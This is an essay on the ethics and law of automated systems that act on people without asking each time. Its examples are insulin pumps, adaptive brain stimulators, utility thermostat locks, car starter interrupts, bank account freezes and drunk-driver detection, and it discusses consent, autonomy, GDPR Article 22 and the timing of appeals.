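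People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they must work out their own doses from their blood sugar, meals and exercise, every day for life. A closed-loop system takes over much of this work. A sensor measures the sugar level every few minutes, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. With the usual hybrid systems, the wearer still counts and enters the carbohydrate in each meal, which a fully closed loop doesn't require.

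Researchers mostly judge these systems by the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46 randomised trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with an ordinary pump, hybrid systems added about 20 percentage points to that share, and the more advanced hybrids added about 24 points, or nearly six hours a day. The true gain may be smaller, because trials with weaker results appear to have gone unpublished. The effect on dangerously low blood sugar was very uncertain.

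In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) followed 319 patients for 13 weeks, all of whom wore a sensor. Time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% with the automatic system and from 51% to 52% without it. Tandem, an equipment maker, paid for the trial. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain of 22 points across ten trials. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes an earlier six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, in which the gain was smaller. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the automatic system and stayed at 59% with a sensor and an ordinary pump.

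Interviews are better evidence about autonomy than blood sugar readings, which a strict doctor could improve while leaving the patient less free. Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, spoke to 11 people who had used a fully closed loop for eight weeks. Several had worried about handing over control. One explained that after years with diabetes, even someone who manages it badly feels that "you don't want to give that control up". All of them came to trust the system, most within a couple of weeks, and they described easier meals out, better moods and relief from constant calculation. But one man had more episodes of low blood sugar than usual, and another thought the insulin worked too slowly.

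These users kept some important choices. They could set their own target and press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to change the delivery for a while. One man raised his target until low readings became occasional, then lowered it a little.

In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* (2019), Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues interviewed 24 adults, teenagers and parents before and after three months with a hybrid system. Most had expected to let it run by itself, but only a minority did. The rest preferred to work with it, for instance by taking extra insulin after an unplanned cake, and some wanted a way to tell it that a busy day was coming. But one parent who kept correcting her son's levels found that they improved when she stopped, because her corrections had been interfering with the software as it learned his pattern. The participants were mostly educated and highly motivated,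 so other patients may want less involvement. Some patients want more, and build their own systems from existing pumps and free software. One in *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life Among Loop Users* said hers was "more in my control" than a commercial one.

The pump pursues an aim that the wearer already has. On Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy, a machine that carries out a desire she endorses does not take away her autonomy, even if it acts at three in the morning. It also lets her give other things the attention that her illness was taking up.

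### Brain stimulators that adjust themselves

A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to relieve the stiffness, slowness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. An ordinary stimulator runs at settings that clinicians choose. An adaptive one measures brain rhythms, usually those of 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tend to strengthen when movement is slow and stiff, and changes the stimulation when their strength crosses a threshold.

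*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reviews ADAPT-PD, the first large trial of such a device at home. In the better of two adaptive modes, patients averaged 1.4 more hours of good movement a day than with constant stimulation. Individual results varied widely, with 22 patients better off in this mode and 13 worse off. About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer good hours with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that they may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. Some may have liked having the newer treatment. In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients chose to keep the adaptive mode, but they knew which mode they were using when they rated it.

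People can want less control over a device as they come to feel more in control of their lives. *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) followed 52 people before and after they received ordinary stimulators. Over six months, the patients felt more in control of their lives and became less interested in controlling the settings. The share who gave reasons for wanting no control of the settings rose from 54% to 77%. Those whose sense of control over their lives grew most tended to lose the most interest in controlling the settings, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). The patients were leaving the settings to a clinical team they trusted, and might feel differently about leaving them to software.

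Merner and colleagues also mention a study of six people with brain implants for epilepsy, in which some felt more in control and others less. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed also raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One expected the problem to be worse in psychiatry, because people rarely think of a tremor as part of who they are but may well think of their mood that way.

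### What consent given once covers

The software in Lawton and colleagues' study set a new insulin rate every ten minutes, or more than 52,000 times a year. No wearer could agree to each change, so wearers rely on standing consent, an agreement given once that covers many later actions. Like an advance decision, this consent may not cover an action the wearer never imagined.

Standing consent seems sound when the person understood the kind of action and the worst it could do, circumstances have not changed much, and she can still withdraw. A pump wearer who can look at her phone, change the target or take the pump off meets these conditions fairly well, but many customers of ordinary companies do not. Allhoff and Henschke (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, distinguish informed consent from assent, which is only saying yes. They note that licence terms for connected devices are so long that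 hardly anyone reads them, and often so generic that reading them would not help much. Unlike a patient, who can question her doctor about a treatment, a customer has nobody to ask about the terms.

Experience with a system can also mislead people about what they agreed to. Suppose a power company adjusts a customer's thermostat ten times each summer and lets her cancel each change. After six summers and 60 mild adjustments, she has good evidence about mild adjustments but none about the clause in her contract that lets the company lock the thermostat in an emergency.

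Dainow describes accounts of autonomy on which a decision made for a person leaves her autonomy intact if she would have agreed to it. This rule works for the pump, since nearly every wearer would agree to a dose that kept her well. It is riskier when a company applies it to its own customers, because the company guesses whether they would agree and benefits from the guess. People's choices when they can easily leave are better evidence of what they would agree to. For example, 44 of the 45 patients who entered the long-term phase of ADAPT-PD kept the adaptive mode.

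Consent is hardest to interpret when the system changes the person who gave it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him permanently manic. Doctors judged him unable to consent while it was on. With it off he was competent but severely disabled, so they asked him then, and he chose to live with it on in a psychiatric hospital. His consent was valid when he gave it, but he could not competently renew or withdraw it once the stimulator was back on, so somebody else would have to notice if the arrangement stopped being good for him.

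### When somebody else chooses the trigger

On 30 August 2022 the utility Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 thermostats in Colorado. The day was hot and the company had unexpectedly lost some generation, according to Colorado Politics' *Xcel Energy remotely adjusts thermostats during power emergency* (2022). The customers had joined a programme that lets Xcel turn down their air conditioning when demand is high, in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year, as the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports. They could normally override the company, but not in an emergency. Xcel had not used its emergency power before in the programme's six years.

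Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes how Tony Talarico tried to turn up the cooling at his partner's house. The temperature was locked at 78 or 79°F, and a message on the thermostat gave an energy emergency as the reason. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F, according to KGUN 9's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during energy emergency*. An Xcel manager replied that the program is voluntary.

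That is a fair answer to a healthy adult who read the terms, particularly as a power failure would have shut off everyone's cooling, but not to a guest, a child or an elderly relative who signed nothing. An emergency override for them would also have reduced Xcel's saving only slightly, by about 2% if 2% of the customers had used it.

Borrowers with poor credit have less choice. Some car lenders in the United States fit a starter-interrupt device, which stops the engine from starting after a missed payment. A borrower can refuse the device only by finding another loan, and there may not be one. In some arrangements an employee sends the command, and in others software does. In 2014 the New York Times reported that about two million cars had these devices. It described a mother in Las Vegas who was three days late with a payment and could not start her van to take her sick daughter to hospital.

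Lenders also make mistakes. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, sued a loan servicer for allegedly disabling cars wrongly at least 7,500 times, including when the borrowers were not in default. California law now requires dealers who lend directly to their customers to disclose the device at the sale, warn the borrower days before using it and again at least 48 hours before, and let the car start for 24 hours in an emergency.

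Banks freeze accounts when software finds a suspicious pattern of payments. In 2020 Bank of America, which handled unemployment benefits for several American states, began using an automated filter that froze accounts based on a few simple warning signs. The bank chose the trigger, and customers could not refuse or override it. Many of the people it caught were honest and had no other income, and they struggled to get the freeze lifted. Regulators fined the bank $225 million in 2022. When a bank reports suspected money laundering, the law may also forbid staff to tell the customer why the account is frozen.

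In 2021 Congress ordered the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require new cars to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. This would be the largest system of this kind, but it does not exist yet. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* lists the options as sensors that sample the air in the car, fingertip readers that measure blood alcohol, and cameras that follow the driver's eyes or head. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off the funding. In February NHTSA told Congress that the error rate near the legal alcohol limit was "unacceptably high". Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a critical column from late October, says NHTSA still had not formally proposed a rule. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* explains that the rumour that cars will have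 a government "kill switch" in 2027 is false.

Because drunk driving is rare, even a very accurate system can stop many sober drivers. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is over the limit, and the system is right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers. In a million trips, it would stop 999 of the 1,000 drunk drivers and also 999 sober ones, so half of the people it stopped would be sober.

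That could still be worthwhile. Drunk driving kills more than 10,000 people a year in the United States, which on these assumptions is about one death for every 23,000 drunk trips. The system would therefore stop about 23,000 sober drivers for each death it prevented. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure American transport officials use, the system would be worthwhile as long as a mistaken stop costs less than about $570 on average. Most would cost far less, but one that traps somebody in the path of a wildfire could kill them. The estimate also assumes that drunk drivers do not find another car.

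| System | Who chose the trigger | Notice | Refusal or override | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Maker, with the wearer's own target | Readings on a phone | Both, at any time | Rarely needed |
| Colorado thermostats | Utility | Message on the screen | Could decline to join; no override that day | Complaint afterwards |
| Starter lock | Lender | Days ahead in California | Only by finding another loan; 24-hour emergency start in California | Dispute with the lender or a complaint to a regulator |
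| Account freeze | Bank, partly to meet legal duties | Often none | Neither | To the bank, then a regulator or ombudsman |
| Impaired-driver detection | Congress, NHTSA and carmakers | Undecided | No refusal in a new car; override undecided | Undecided |

### Other people's respect and other people's power

A person can gain or lose more than options when a machine acts on her. Philosophers who defend relational autonomy hold that people become and remain self-governing partly through how others treat them. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that recognition from others is part of autonomy itself, along with self-respect and the capacity to govern oneself. They do not think a machine can literally respect anyone, so the duty of respect falls on the people who design and use it.

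On this view, the insulin pump has a benefit that blood sugar readings do not measure. Parents in Lawton and colleagues' study nagged their teenagers less and let younger children go to sleepovers and on school trips, because they and the teachers trusted that the children would be safe. The children gained independence because other people treated them as able to manage. A frozen bank account can have the opposite effect, because the customer has to prove her honesty, perhaps to staff who are not allowed to tell her what she is suspected of.

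People seem to expect this kind of respect from automatic systems in their own homes. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) showed 32 people deliberately absurd scenarios, including one in which a house sends its owner's car away for recycling to cut his emissions. The participants expected a system to make its behaviour understandable, keep to social norms and coordinate with the people living there, and they wanted to be able to control it. Because the scenarios were fictional, the responses are better evidence of what people expect than of what they would tolerate from a real thermostat that saved them money.

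Some limits matter more than others. Laitinen and Sahlgren use the philosopher Charles Taylor's example of a red light, which interferes with a driver but hardly violates her autonomy, while a restriction on her religion would. For most customers, a few hours at 79°F is closer to the red light, but a borrower whose car will not start can lose her job.

The second idea is freedom from another's unchecked power, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls non-domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind and the slave could do nothing about it. On this view, a person can lose freedom before anyone interferes with her. Xcel held its emergency power over customers for six years before using it. A borrower who has never missed a payment still has to consider what the lender might do to her car, and may put up with a wrong charge for that reason.

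Pettit judges power by whether the person subject to it can check it. Xcel's customers could leave the programme, and a state commission regulates the company, so its power over them was fairly limited. A lender's power over someone with no other source of credit is much less limited, although California's rules reduce it. The pump's wearer can take it off, but she depends on a manufacturer that can change the pump's software, which may be one reason some people build their own.

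Automation can also reduce this kind of power. A traffic officer may wave his friends through and stop people he dislikes, whereas an alcohol sensor applies the same threshold to everybody. If the threshold is public and voters can change it, a driver may be less at other people's mercy. The advantage disappears if the maker keeps the test secret or can alter it for one person. A learned model may also treat some groups worse without anyone intending it.

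### Preventing a wrong act

A car that will not start for a drunk driver also takes away his chance to do the right thing and leave it parked. In 2011 the philosopher John Harris made a similar objection to drugs that would make people incapable of acting badly, arguing that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has raised the same concern about technology that makes it impossible to break a rule. In his view, a moral community needs people who do right because it is right, and if machines prevent every wrong, nobody can tell whether such people still exist.

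But in 2019 a driver at almost four times the legal limit killed five relatives of Rana Abbas Taylor, for whose family Congress named the drunk-driving law. Their deaths took away every later choice they would have made, which is a great loss to accept for his opportunity to show good character. A driver with the lock still has plenty of opportunities to show it, because he can decide how much to drink, arrange a lift beforehand and be honest with his family about his drinking. By the time he reaches the car, alcohol has weakened the judgement that Harris wants to protect. A man who knows this about himself might welcome the lock, as the F-16 pilots came to welcome a system that would pull them out of a dive.

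A stronger version of the objection is that breaking a rule is sometimes right, even for drunk driving, where the safety reply seems decisive. A woman slightly over the limit may have to drive away from a violent partner. A court could excuse her afterwards, but an automatic lock would stop her from driving regardless of the reason. California's supreme court objected to spring guns on the same grounds. People also change bad laws by disobeying them. If machines had enforced the seating rules on Alabama buses in 1955, Rosa Parks could not have refused to give up her seat. So the case for making a wrong act impossible is strongest where hardly anyone has a good reason to do it and the victims cannot protect themselves, and much weaker for a late car payment.

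### Legal rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

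The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by adding a clerk who approved whatever the software proposed. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would get no explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. The ruling gives people some of the protection Wagner wanted against humans who only rubber-stamp a machine's decisions.

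It does not define "strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores and 5 of every 100 with high ones, the score may be settling most cases, or a careful lending officer may be agreeing with a very accurate score. To tell which, a court would need to know what else the officer looked at and whether she had the authority to disagree with the score.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not make sense of it, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If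 the credit agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform the person, hear her objections and provide human intervention on request. The Act treats a decision as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a clerk approves without reading should still count as automated.

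From 1 January 2027, companies must follow rules from California's privacy regulator on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. A company must give notice beforehand and explain the decision on request. It must also let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the difference between a nurse who judges each dose and one who only presses "confirm". The rules exempt information that banks hold under federal privacy law, so they don't cover many account freezes.

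These laws suit a refused loan better than a sense-and-respond system, because they apply to decisions about an individual that are based on personal data. A landmine uses no personal data. When a utility locks 22,000 thermostats because a power station has failed, it has not assessed any individual customer. A European version of the impaired-driver mandate would probably fit the exception for decisions that a law authorises.

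### Review after the action is done

Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to respond to a request for human intervention, and can take two more if the case is complex. The Colorado thermostat lock lasted only a few hours, so even an excellent review of Talarico's complaint could have met that deadline and still come long after the lock ended.

Whether review helps depends on how long the harm lasts. Suppose the action would do harm at a steady rate for D days, a review takes r days, and there is a chance q that the reviewer reverses a mistake. If r is less than D, the share of the harm that review prevents is, on average,

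q(1 − r/D)

If a mistaken freeze would last 60 days, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time prevents about 73% of the harm by answering in five days, but only 40% by answering in 30. A review that takes longer than the freeze would last prevents none of it. These figures assume that harm builds up at a steady rate, which it rarely does. A customer whose rent is due on the third day may lose more that day than in the next 20, so even a five-day review could come too late for her.

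A late review can still lead to compensation. It can also improve the rule, which matters more for a system that will act thousands of times. The people acted on are the best source of evidence about false alarms, because the owner may never find out that a blocked payment was honest. If a bank reviewed 200 random freezes and found 120 of the customers had done nothing wrong, it would know its threshold was too low, and raising it would help people who had never complained.

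An override or a second test helps a person facing a locked screen more than an appeal does. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who opposes the American mandate, asked in a speech, "How do you appeal your sentence" once the car has judged you (Blaze Media, *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars*, 2026). The law itself requires no appeal, human review or time limit on a lockout, according to Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming*. NHTSA could still include such protections in its rule.

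California's 24-hour start, for example, lets a borrower drive to the hospital first and argue about the payment later, and the lender loses at most a day. The same override in a car that detects alcohol would also let drunk drivers go. A second test with a different kind of sensor would suit that case better. If each sensor independently mistakes one sober driver in 1,000 for a drunk one, the second would release 999 of every 1,000 sober drivers the first had stopped, within minutes. A driver with a medical condition that misleads both sensors would still need another way to start the car.
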